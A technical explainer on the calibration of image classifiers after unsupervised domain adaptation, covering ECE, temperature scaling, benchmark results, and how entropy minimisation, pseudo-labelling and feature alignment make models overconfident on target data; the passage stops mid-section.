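# Calibration of domain-adapted models on unlabelled target data: why confidence goes wrong and how post-hoc methods try to correct it

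## What does it mean for a domain-adapted model to be calibrated?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning techniques in which a classifier learns from a source domain, where every example is labelled, and adapts to a target domain, where there are plenty of examples but no labels. Most research in the field measures success by accuracy on the target, which is different from calibration. A model is calibrated if the probability it attaches to a prediction matches how often such predictions are right. For example, if a calibrated model is 90% confident on each of a thousand images, about 900 of those predictions are correct.

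A classifier might learn to name everyday objects in photographs and then have to name the same objects in clip art. Its developers have a labelled set of photographs, $D_s=\{(x_s^i,y_s^i)\}_{i=1}^{n_s}$, which they split into training and validation parts, and a set of unlabelled clip-art images, $D_t=\{x_t^i\}_{i=1}^{n_t}$. During adaptation, the model trains on the labelled training photographs and the clip art, either together or one after the other. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who wants to correct the model's confidence can use only the labelled validation photographs, the clip art, and the model's outputs on both. The validation photographs have to stay out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can keep lowering its training loss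 just by growing more confident, so its confidence on those images is a poor guide to how it behaves on other images. Researchers have the clip-art labels in experiments, though not in deployment, and use them only to score the finished result.

### The benchmarks

Adapting a model from photographs to clip art is a benchmark task from Office-Home, a dataset that Venkateswara and colleagues released with *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) because they thought existing collections were too small for deep learning. Most calibration experiments now use one or more of five image collections, and *Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses all five.

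| Benchmark | Images | Classes | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 4,110 | 31 | Amazon product pictures, webcam photos, DSLR photos: background and camera |
| Office-Home | about 15,500 | 65 | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World: medium and style |
| VisDA-2017 | over 200,000 | 12 | Synthetic renderings to real images |
| DomainNet | about 600,000 in full | 126 in the subset used for calibration | Real, Clipart, Painting, Sketch: medium and style |
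| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 target sketches | 1,000 | ImageNet photographs to sketches |

In the standard, closed-set version of these tasks, both domains contain the same classes. Hu and colleagues also use a partial-set version of Office-Home in which some source classes never occur in the target, so the class frequencies change along with the look of the images.

### Ways of adapting

Some methods of adapting a model from photographs to clip art act directly on its confidence, while others hardly affect it. *A Unified Framework for Heterogeneous Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) sorts the deep-learning methods into alignment, self-training and regularisation.

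Alignment methods try to make the features of the two domains (the network's internal representations of images) similar, so that a decision rule learned on photographs also works on clip art. One way is to add a distance between the two feature distributions to the training loss. The usual distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which DAN and DDC use (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020, *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*). Adversarial alignment replaces this fixed distance with a second network, the domain discriminator, which learns to classify features as source or target. Meanwhile, the feature extractor learns to produce features that the discriminator can't classify correctly. DANN is the basic version, and CDAN, the method used for the results below, also conditions the discriminator on the classifier's predictions.

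Self-training uses the model's own predictions on the clip art, typically only the confident ones, as pseudo-labels and trains on them as if they were true. Entropy-type regularisers need no explicit pseudo-labels and instead penalise the model for spreading its probability over several classes for a target image. Minimum class confusion (MCC) and batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) are well-known relatives of plain entropy minimisation. Self-training and these regularisers both reward confidence on target images without checking whether the predictions are correct, which is one reason adapted models tend to be overconfident.

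In source-free adaptation, the developer has only the source model because the source photographs are unavailable, perhaps for privacy reasons. This restriction on the data can be combined with several of these techniques. Hu and colleagues distinguish a white-box setting, in which the developer can adapt the source model itself (SHOT is the example they test), from a black-box setting, in which the developer can only query it for predictions (DINE). In both settings, a developer who never had the photographs has no labelled validation set and so can't use any calibration method that needs one.

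### Confidence and its errors

For an input $x$ the last layer of the network produces one real number per class, the logits $z=(z_1,\dots,z_K)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\sigma(z)_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

The prediction $\hat y$ is the class with the largest value, and the confidence $\hat p=\max_k \sigma(z)_k$ is that value. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities whatever the network has learned, so nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that they are good ones. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

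$$P(\hat y=y \mid \hat p=p)=p \quad\text{for all } p\in[0,1].$$

The probability here is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration is a property of a model and a distribution together. A model can be calibrated on photographs and badly miscalibrated on clip art. For a domain-adapted model, the distribution that matters is the target distribution. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) emphasizes that the model's confidences on target data can be computed without labels. Measuring how often its predictions are correct, however, requires labels.

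A classifier can also be calibrated without being accurate. With 65 equally common classes, a model that assigned probability 1/65 to every class for every image would satisfy the definition but be no more accurate than random guessing.

With finitely many images nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$, so the standard measure groups predictions by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights it by the bin's share of the $n$ images:

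$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo and colleagues use 15 bins. Three are enough to see how it works. Suppose the adapted classifier labels 100 clip-art images with these (invented) results:

| Confidence bin | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
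| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The ECE is $0.1\times0.08+0.3\times0.10+0.6\times0.25=0.188$, or 18.8%. Most of it comes from the top bin, which has both the largest gap and the most images. Overall accuracy is 53% and mean confidence is 71.8%. The difference is also 18.8 points because the model is overconfident in every bin. If the model were underconfident in one bin, that bin's gap would partly cancel the others in the overall averages, and the ECE would be larger than the difference between those averages.

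When users rely on such confidences, some mistakes go uncaught. In medical imaging, Penso explains, predictions with low confidence go to a physician for review, and a confident wrong prediction skips that review. Suppose a hospital adapts a diagnostic network to images from a new scanner, lets every case above two-thirds confidence through unreviewed, and gets results like those in the table. The stated confidence implies about 6 errors among the 60 unreviewed cases, but there are 21. The hospital may well have chosen the adapted network because it was more accurate than the old one on the new scanner. That choice can be right even though the review threshold, set on the old data, now lets too many errors through. Guo and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where a car should rely on its other sensors when the obstacle detector has low confidence. An overconfident detector fails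 to trigger that fallback. Bad confidence can also affect training. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, notes that the selection of pseudo-labels depends on confidence, so bad confidence can let wrong labels into further training.

Fixed bin widths have a drawback that the table already hints at: a well-trained model puts most images in the top bins, and the bottom ones stay nearly empty. Adaptive ECE moves the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of images, and the weights then become equal:

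$$\mathrm{adaECE}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the 60 images with confidence above two-thirds would fill nearly two of the three bins instead of one. Penso considers this measure more robust and uses it throughout. Any binned score still depends on the choice of bins and has other weaknesses.

Two older measures work image by image and need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy, looks only at the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score takes the squared distance between the whole probability vector and the correct answer. With $y_k=1$ for the true class and 0 otherwise,

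$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k\log\sigma(z)_k,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\sigma(z)_k-y_k\bigr)^2.$$

An image whose true class gets probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the NLL; one whose true class gets 0.01 adds 4.61, and the penalty has no upper limit. The Brier score never exceeds 2. (Some authors divide it by the number of classes. Hu and colleagues print the formula that way, which would cap the score at about 0.016 for 126 classes, but they report values near 0.57 on a DomainNet task, so those figures evidently leave the division out.)

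The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules: a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, as the useless 1/65 model shows, but it isolates calibration better. Wang and colleagues prefer ECE because the Brier score mixes calibration with the model's ability to separate the classes, and NLL can overweight very small probabilities. A drop in the Brier score or NLL can mean only that the model has become more accurate.

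### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration corrects the outputs of a finished model and leaves its weights alone. The standard method, which Guo and colleagues made popular, is temperature scaling: divide all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax, so that the new confidence is

$$\hat q=\max_k\,\sigma(z/T)_k.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.84 at $T=1$, falls to 0.63 at $T=2$ and rises to 0.98 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ grows, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$.

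Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class. If $z_a>z_b$ and $T$ is positive, then $z_a/T>z_b/T$. The exponential preserves that order, and all classes share the same denominator, so the class with the largest logit still has the highest probability on every image and accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among all calibrators that apply a linear map to the logits, only temperature scaling leaves the predictions unchanged. This is convenient in domain adaptation, where the developer has already worked to improve target accuracy and has no target labels to detect a loss.

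To choose $T$, one takes a labelled validation set $V$ and minimises the average NLL:

$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in V}-\log\sigma(z_i/T)_{y_i}.$$

Correct predictions push the temperature down, because sharper probabilities lower their loss, and wrong predictions push it up. Mattei and Loureiro show that the objective is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum if the model makes at least one mistake on the validation set. At that minimum, the average loss equals the loss one would expect if the scaled probabilities were true. If the model gets every validation image right, the best temperature approaches zero. NLL is the usual objective, but Penso fits $T$ by minimising adaptive ECE directly, citing evidence that this calibrates better.

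Temperature scaling fits only one number, yet Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible calibrator that multiplies the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the validation images and raised the ECE to 25.49%. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, and domain adaptation is designed for cases where they do not.

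What a developer can do is fit $T$ on the validation photographs, using the adapted model's logits and the photographs' labels. The result is the source temperature. The oracle temperature comes from the same calculation on the clip art with its true labels, so it is available only to researchers who hold those labels back for scoring. It serves as a benchmark for how far a single number could take the model. (It minimises NLL, so another temperature could in principle reach a slightly lower ECE.)

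Hu and colleagues report that a model adapted from photographs to clip art with CDAN is right on 53.33% of the clip art. They report an ECE of 21.41% without correction, 12.55% with the source temperature and 3.48% with the oracle temperature. The source temperature therefore removes 8.9 points of error, just under half of the 17.9 that the oracle removes. Clip art is a hard target, but the pattern also holds on average across all twelve Office-Home tasks, where CDAN's ECE is 14.62% uncorrected, 7.88% with the source temperature and 2.66% with the oracle. Temperature scaling is evidently flexible enough to correct most of the miscalibration, but it is hard to find the right $T$ when only the photographs have labels.

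## Why do confidence and accuracy come apart when the data change?

Part of the overconfidence on clip art arises without adaptation. A network trained only on photographs is usually overconfident even on new photographs, and when the images change, its accuracy tends to fall further than its confidence.

### Overconfidence from ordinary training

NLL, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident on images it already gets right. That extra confidence can increase the loss on new images, as a two-class problem shows. Call the difference between the two logits the margin. A correctly classified image with a margin of 4 adds $\ln(1+e^{-4})=0.018$ to the loss. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 8 and cuts that to 0.0003, without changing any prediction. But the network gets some new images wrong, and for a mistake with a margin of 4, the same doubling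 raises the loss from 4.02 to 8.00.

Guo and colleagues saw the effect while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both fell when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). For the rest of training, test NLL rose as the network overfitted, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. In the two-class problem, the same fall in error raises the average NLL from 1.18 to 2.16 if every margin also grows from 4 to 8. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network is therefore likely to keep an overconfident one.

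Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew as networks became deeper and wider. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well after it had stopped improving accuracy. They do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration, though one would expect a penalty that discourages large logits to help.

### Confidence far from the training data

A single temperature can correct most of this miscalibration on images like those in the training set, but unfamiliar inputs are harder to correct. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move farther from the training data in almost any direction.

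The proof concerns ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each, $f(x)=Vx+a$. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex and there are only finitely many, so $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

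$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k-v_j,\,x\rangle+a_k-a_j,$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. If no two rows are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, then for almost every $x$ one class pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows this down but leaves the limit at 1.

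Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, but the experiments suggest that the problem occurs with images too. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its average confidence on the test images was 94.9%. On inputs that belong to none of the classes, confidence should be about 10%, which corresponds to equal probability for each class. Instead, it averaged 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise.

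Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from distances to the training points, become almost uniformly unsure far from the data. They made ReLU networks less confident on some unfamiliar images by penalising high confidence on noise images and their close neighbours during training. Average confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the CIFAR-10 ones but show different things. This is discouraging for domain adaptation, where the new images are usually related to the old ones. Low confidence on everything unfamiliar would also be wrong, because some unfamiliar images, such as a clip-art chair, still belong to a class the model knows. Confidence needs to fall by as much as accuracy does, and the architecture doesn't ensure this.

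For images, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) argues that shifts mostly alter high-frequency patterns, such as fine texture, which networks use as shortcuts to make overconfident predictions. This seems plausible for blur or sensor noise. Going from photographs to clip art also changes shapes and colours, so texture is unlikely to be the full explanation there.

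### Measuring the gap under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the standard early measurements in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using networks without any adaptation. They trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, fitted temperatures on clean validation images, and measured ECE on 80 distorted versions of each test set (16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities). They also trained a model to predict clicks on online ads, using the Criteo dataset of 37 million examples, and simulated shift by replacing category values with random ones at increasing rates.

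The table gives the quartiles of ECE, in percent, over the altered versions of each dataset. Each ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature from clean data | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
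| ImageNet | No correction | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature from clean data | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Criteo | No correction | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Criteo | Temperature from clean data | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Criteo | Ensemble | 4.4 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

On the image data, a temperature fitted on clean images clearly improved calibration, but it helped less where the error was larger. On CIFAR-10 it removed more than 60% of the median calibration error but only about 38% of the upper-quartile error. On the Criteo advertising data it made calibration worse at all three quartiles. Ensembles did best on distorted images, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, but on Criteo even the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than the single uncorrected network. Good calibration on clean test data did not usually carry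 over to shifted data with any of the methods.

These were networks of 2019 under artificial distortions. Both limitations matter, because later networks start from a different place.

### Do newer networks have the same problem?

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. This contradicts Minderer and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy and calibration were improving together.

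Under shift, the older networks behaved as expected from the 2019 results. Their ECE rose by between 1.6 and 5.1 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while the ECE of the newer networks fell by between 2.2 and 3.7 points. Hekler and colleagues explain this fall as two errors partly cancelling. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, and in the newer networks this happened to offset some of their initial underconfidence. The newer networks still weren't all well calibrated on ImageNet-V2, since ConvNeXt's ECE fell by at most 3.7 points and so remained at least 5.7%.

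Temperature scaling can improve calibration on ordinary photographs but worsen it on heavily distorted ones. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%. On the distorted images of ImageNet-C, however, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five severity levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It is doubtful how far these results extend beyond web photographs, because Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers in both generations on four medical datasets.

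Large-scale pretraining seems to improve calibration when the data change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and a move from real images to other media in DomainNet. Some models were trained from random weights and others were fine-tuned from large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. The fine-tuned models were significantly better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, whichever calibration strategy the researchers used. This doesn't mean that the fine-tuned models were well calibrated in absolute terms.

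*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of pretrained encoders for satellite and aerial imagery, still reports calibration failures on corrupted images. The study trained only a small classifier on top of frozen encoders, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning would have removed the failures. Across 16 encoders, a Gaussian-process classifier was the least overconfident under shift at similar accuracy, but its ECE on clean images was worse.

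So we can no longer safely assume that a network is overconfident on its source domain. The finding that distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy has held up much better.

### Why the source temperature is too low

A small example shows what this does to temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class model gives every input a margin of 4 in favour of the class it predicts, in both domains. Its confidence is always $1/(1+e^{-4})=0.98$. Dividing the logits by $T$ changes that to $p=1/(1+e^{-4/T})$, and if a fraction $a$ of the predictions is correct, the average NLL is

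$$-a\ln p-(1-a)\ln(1-p).$$

This is smallest at $p=a$, where confidence equals accuracy, and solving for the temperature gives

$$T^*=\frac{4}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

With 90% accuracy on the source, the best temperature is $4/\ln(0.9/0.1)=1.82$. If accuracy on the target is 60%, the best temperature for the target is $4/\ln(0.6/0.4)=9.9$. A developer with only source labels would use 1.82, which lowers target confidence to 0.90. Since target accuracy is 0.60, this reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy only from 38 points to 30.

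Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, trace the fitted temperature to the balance between correct and wrong predictions. In the gradient of the loss with respect to the scaled margin $4/T$, each correct prediction has weight $1-p$ and each wrong one has weight $p$ in the opposite direction. For ten source images at $T=1.82$, the nine correct predictions contribute $9\times0.1=0.9$ and the single wrong one contributes $0.9$, so the temperature doesn't change. For ten target images at the same temperature, the six correct predictions contribute 0.6 and the four wrong ones 3.6. Fitting on target labels would raise the temperature until $p$ fell to 0.6. Without those labels the developer can't count the mistakes, and in this example the logits look the same in both domains.

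Real networks usually become somewhat less confident on unfamiliar images. If the margin on the target fell by half, to 2, the source temperature would give a confidence of 0.75, still 15 points too high. The margin would have to fall to 0.74 for the network to be calibrated at that temperature.

A single temperature also cannot suit both domains. At 9.9, the model would be 30 points underconfident on the source. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice, where better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data. Someone who will use the model only on the target can accept worse calibration on the source.

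The same arithmetic can explain what happened to EVA. Suppose a model has a margin of 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82, and its source accuracy is 90%. The model is underconfident, so the fitted temperature is 0.68, which raises its confidence to 0.90. If accuracy then falls to 80% on shifted images, the original confidence is about 2 points too high and the corrected confidence is 10 points too high.

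Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, report temperatures for real models adapted with CDAN+E, a variant of CDAN, on nine Office-Home tasks. They chose temperatures by minimising adaptive ECE. Their table lists the source and oracle temperatures, along with those from CPCS and TransCal, two methods that give more weight to source images resembling the target.

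| Task | Source | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art to Real-World | 1.96 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| Art to Clipart | 2.02 | 0.57 | 1.86 | 3.61 |
| Art to Product | 2.02 | 1.49 | 2.39 | 2.73 |
| Clipart to Real-World | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 2.42 |
| Clipart to Product | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 2.73 |
| Clipart to Art | 2.06 | 2.05 | 1.62 | 2.81 |
| Product to Real-World | 1.63 | 1.93 | 1.03 | 2.24 |
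| Product to Clipart | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 3.49 |
| Product to Art | 1.68 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 3.37 |
| Average | 1.87 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.86 |

Every temperature that relies on source labels is below the oracle's, on every task. Penso and Goldberger attribute this to the model being more accurate on the source than on the target, so the labelled images make its confidence look more justified than it is on the target. The average gap between 1.87 and 2.86 is far smaller than the one between 1.82 and 9.9, but it still affects calibration substantially. Adaptive ECE averages 31.34% without correction, 16.73% with the source temperature and 5.22% with the oracle. These models have already been adapted, so some of the gap may come from the adaptation objective.

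On average, the two weighting methods moved the source temperature further from the oracle temperature, although they were designed to bring it closer. On both tasks with clip art as the target, CPCS produced temperatures below 1, which made an overconfident model even more confident. On the art-to-clip-art task, adaptive ECE rose from 42.62% with no correction to 49.78% with CPCS.

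## Why does adaptation often make overconfidence worse?

Adaptation usually raises accuracy on the target. Wang and colleagues found that adapted models were more accurate there than networks trained only on the source, but also had a higher ECE. They called this a dilemma and concluded that adaptation methods trade calibration for accuracy. If confidence had stayed the same, the higher accuracy would have made an overconfident model better calibrated, so confidence must have risen by more than accuracy.

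The training objectives may explain why adaptation often makes overconfidence worse. None of them depends on whether a target prediction is correct, and several keep improving as the model grows more confident.

### Entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k.$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Many adaptation methods add the average entropy of the target predictions to the training loss.

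In a two-class problem, a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58. If the network triples its logits, the margin becomes 3, confidence rises to 0.95 and entropy falls to 0.19, but the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The same happens with more than two classes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* that lowering the temperature, which scales up the logits, always lowers the entropy unless all the logits are equal.

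The derivative shows how this plays out during training. For a margin $m$ in favour of the predicted class, with confidence $p$,

$$\frac{dH}{dm}=-m\,p(1-p).$$

This is negative for every positive margin, so lowering the entropy of an image widens its margin, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The effect is strongest at a margin of about 1.5 and almost vanishes for images very close to the decision boundary. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to a multiplier in the entropy gradient that amplifies confidence. In the two-class case, the factor $m$ has this role. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) notes that two-class entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't distinguish between two models that are equally confident in opposite labels.

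Entropy minimisation can still improve accuracy. If the clip-art images of each class form a cluster, a decision boundary that cuts through a cluster makes the predictions for many images uncertain. Moving the boundary into the gap between clusters lowers the entropy and may correct some predictions. But once the boundary is in the gap, larger logits continue to lower the loss.

A model could also reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how SHOT guards against this by minimising the entropy of each prediction while maximising the entropy of the average prediction over a batch. Both terms are optimal when the model is 100% confident on every image and predicts all classes equally often, so the second term prevents collapse onto one class but doesn't limit confidence.

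### Batch nuclear-norm maximisation

Batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) rewards confidence and diversity with a single number. Put the softmax outputs for a batch of $B$ images into a matrix $A$, with one row per image and one column for each of the $C$ classes. *Towards Discriminability and Diversity* (2020), which introduced BNM, represents confidence by the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is largest when every row contains a single 1. The rank of the matrix represents diversity. BNM maximises the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$, the sum of the singular values, which approximates the rank and also limits how small the Frobenius norm can be. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) gives the bounds as

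$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\|A\|_*\le\|A\|_F\le\|A\|_*\le\sqrt{D}\,\|A\|_F,\qquad D=\min(B,C).$$

With two images and two classes, the nuclear norm is 1 if the model gives both classes probability 0.5 on both images, and 1.41 if it is certain that both images belong to the same class. If it assigns the images to different classes with confidence $p$, the norm is $2p$, so it rises from 1.4 at 70% confidence to 2 at 100%. Swapping the two predictions doesn't change the norm, so if one image shows a chair and the other a lamp, BNM gives the same score to a model that labels both correctly with certainty and a model that swaps the labels with certainty.

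### Hard pseudo-labels

A hard pseudo-label is the model's predicted class, so the self-training loss on an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. This loss is lowest at $p=1$, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.6 on each of ten target images and gets six of them right. In training on the true labels, the six correct predictions would push the confidence up with a total weight of $6\times0.4=2.4$, and the four wrong ones would push it down with $4\times0.6=2.4$, so the confidence would stay at 0.6. With pseudo-labels, all ten predictions count as correct, so they push the confidence up with a total weight of $10\times0.4=4.0$ and nothing pushes it down. If training continues until confidence is close to 100% and accuracy stays at 60%, the model ends up about 40 points overconfident.

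Many methods use pseudo-labels only for images above a confidence threshold. This should make the labels more accurate, but if 80% of them are correct, training on them still leads to a gap of about 20 points between confidence and accuracy on those images. Soft pseudo-labels, which keep the whole probability vector, don't have this effect if they exactly match the model's current output, because the gradient of the loss is then zero. Hard pseudo-labels push confidence up because they round the largest probability up to 1.

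Pseudo-labels can also come from a classifier separate from the model's own. *Domain Adaptation with Auxiliary Target Domain-Oriented Classifier* (2020) introduced ATDOC, which builds a non-parametric classifier from a memory of all the target images and uses it to supply the labels. When this classifier's label disagrees with the network's prediction, the loss lowers the network's confidence. By the same arithmetic as before, if the two classifiers agree on 90% of images, the loss is lowest when the network's confidence is 90%. If only 60% of the predictions were correct, that would still be 30 points too high, compared with 40 points at 100% confidence.

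### Alignment

The losses used in adversarial alignment and moment matching have no term for confidence, but they can raise it by changing the features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that if the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predicted classes. The network also computes its confidence from the features, so confidence must have the same distribution in both domains too. Under perfect alignment, a model that averages 90% confidence on the photographs would also average 90% on the clip art. If its accuracy were 90% on the photographs and 60% on the clip art, the source temperature would leave the 30-point gap unchanged. This would be the same situation as in the earlier temperature example, where the logits looked the same in both domains.

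Differences in class frequency make this worse. If half of the photographs but only a tenth of the clip-art images show chairs, a perfectly aligned model still predicts "chair" for half of the clip art, so at least 40% of all its clip-art predictions must be wrong.

Even with equal class frequencies, alignment can place target images in the region of the wrong source class. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a one-dimensional problem in which a single rule classifies both domains perfectly, yet after perfect alignment a smaller source error means a larger target error. In one such problem, source points lie between −1 and 0 and target points between 1 and 2. Class A covers everything from −0.5 to 1.5, and class B covers the rest. Shifting the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1,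 so no discriminator can tell them apart. Class A then occupies the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target. A classifier that labels every source point correctly will therefore mislabel every target point, with the same confidence in both domains.

In practice, alignment is less perfect and its failures are less extreme. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that even when a problem is solvable, the learned features may predict labels better on the source than on the target. Penso and Goldberger found that models adapted with DANN, DANN+E and CDAN+E on Office-Home all remained more accurate on the source. If alignment makes confidence similar across domains but doesn't close this accuracy gap, the model will be overconfident on the target.

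### Do accuracy and calibration error rise together?

Wang and colleagues compared a source-only network with networks adapted using DANN, CDAN, MCD and MDD on all twelve Office-Home tasks. (MCD trains two classifiers to agree on the target, and MDD is based on a theory of classification margins.) They used a ResNet-50 for every network and ran each experiment ten times. The adapted networks had a higher ECE, and the same pattern appeared on four Office-31 tasks, on ImageNet-Sketch, and with four more methods, including BNM. Because they compared networks with and without adaptation, the adaptation itself probably caused the increase.

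The more accurate of two adapted models can still be the better calibrated one. Wang and colleagues describe MDD as the state of the art in accuracy, and its ECE averages 23.0% over the twelve Office-Home tasks, compared with 27.9% for CDAN and 28.8% for MCD.

Hu and colleagues also followed accuracy and calibration within a single training run. They adapted a model from art to clip art with ATDOC and measured both at several points:

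| Training iteration | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE with oracle temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 21.51 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 11.11 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 11.25 | 7.71 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 37.25 | 11.74 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 40.64 | 16.38 | 2.31 |
| 500 | 45.73 | 21.48 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 49.00 | 22.28 | 1.89 |

The model started with accuracy close to random guessing and far too much confidence. Its ECE fell over the first ten iterations, then rose along with accuracy. Between iterations 100 and 1,000, accuracy rose by 8.4 points and ECE by 5.9. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose by about 14 points. The ECE with the oracle temperature stayed around 2%, so most of the growing error came from the scale of the logits.

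This is one run on one task, and the network was learning from labelled art while it adapted to the clip art. Ordinary training can also inflate confidence while accuracy improves, so we can't tell from this run how much of the increase came from adaptation. A matching run without the ATDOC term would help separate the effect of adaptation from that of ordinary training.

The comparison of finished models by Hu and colleagues is more informative about the choice of objective:

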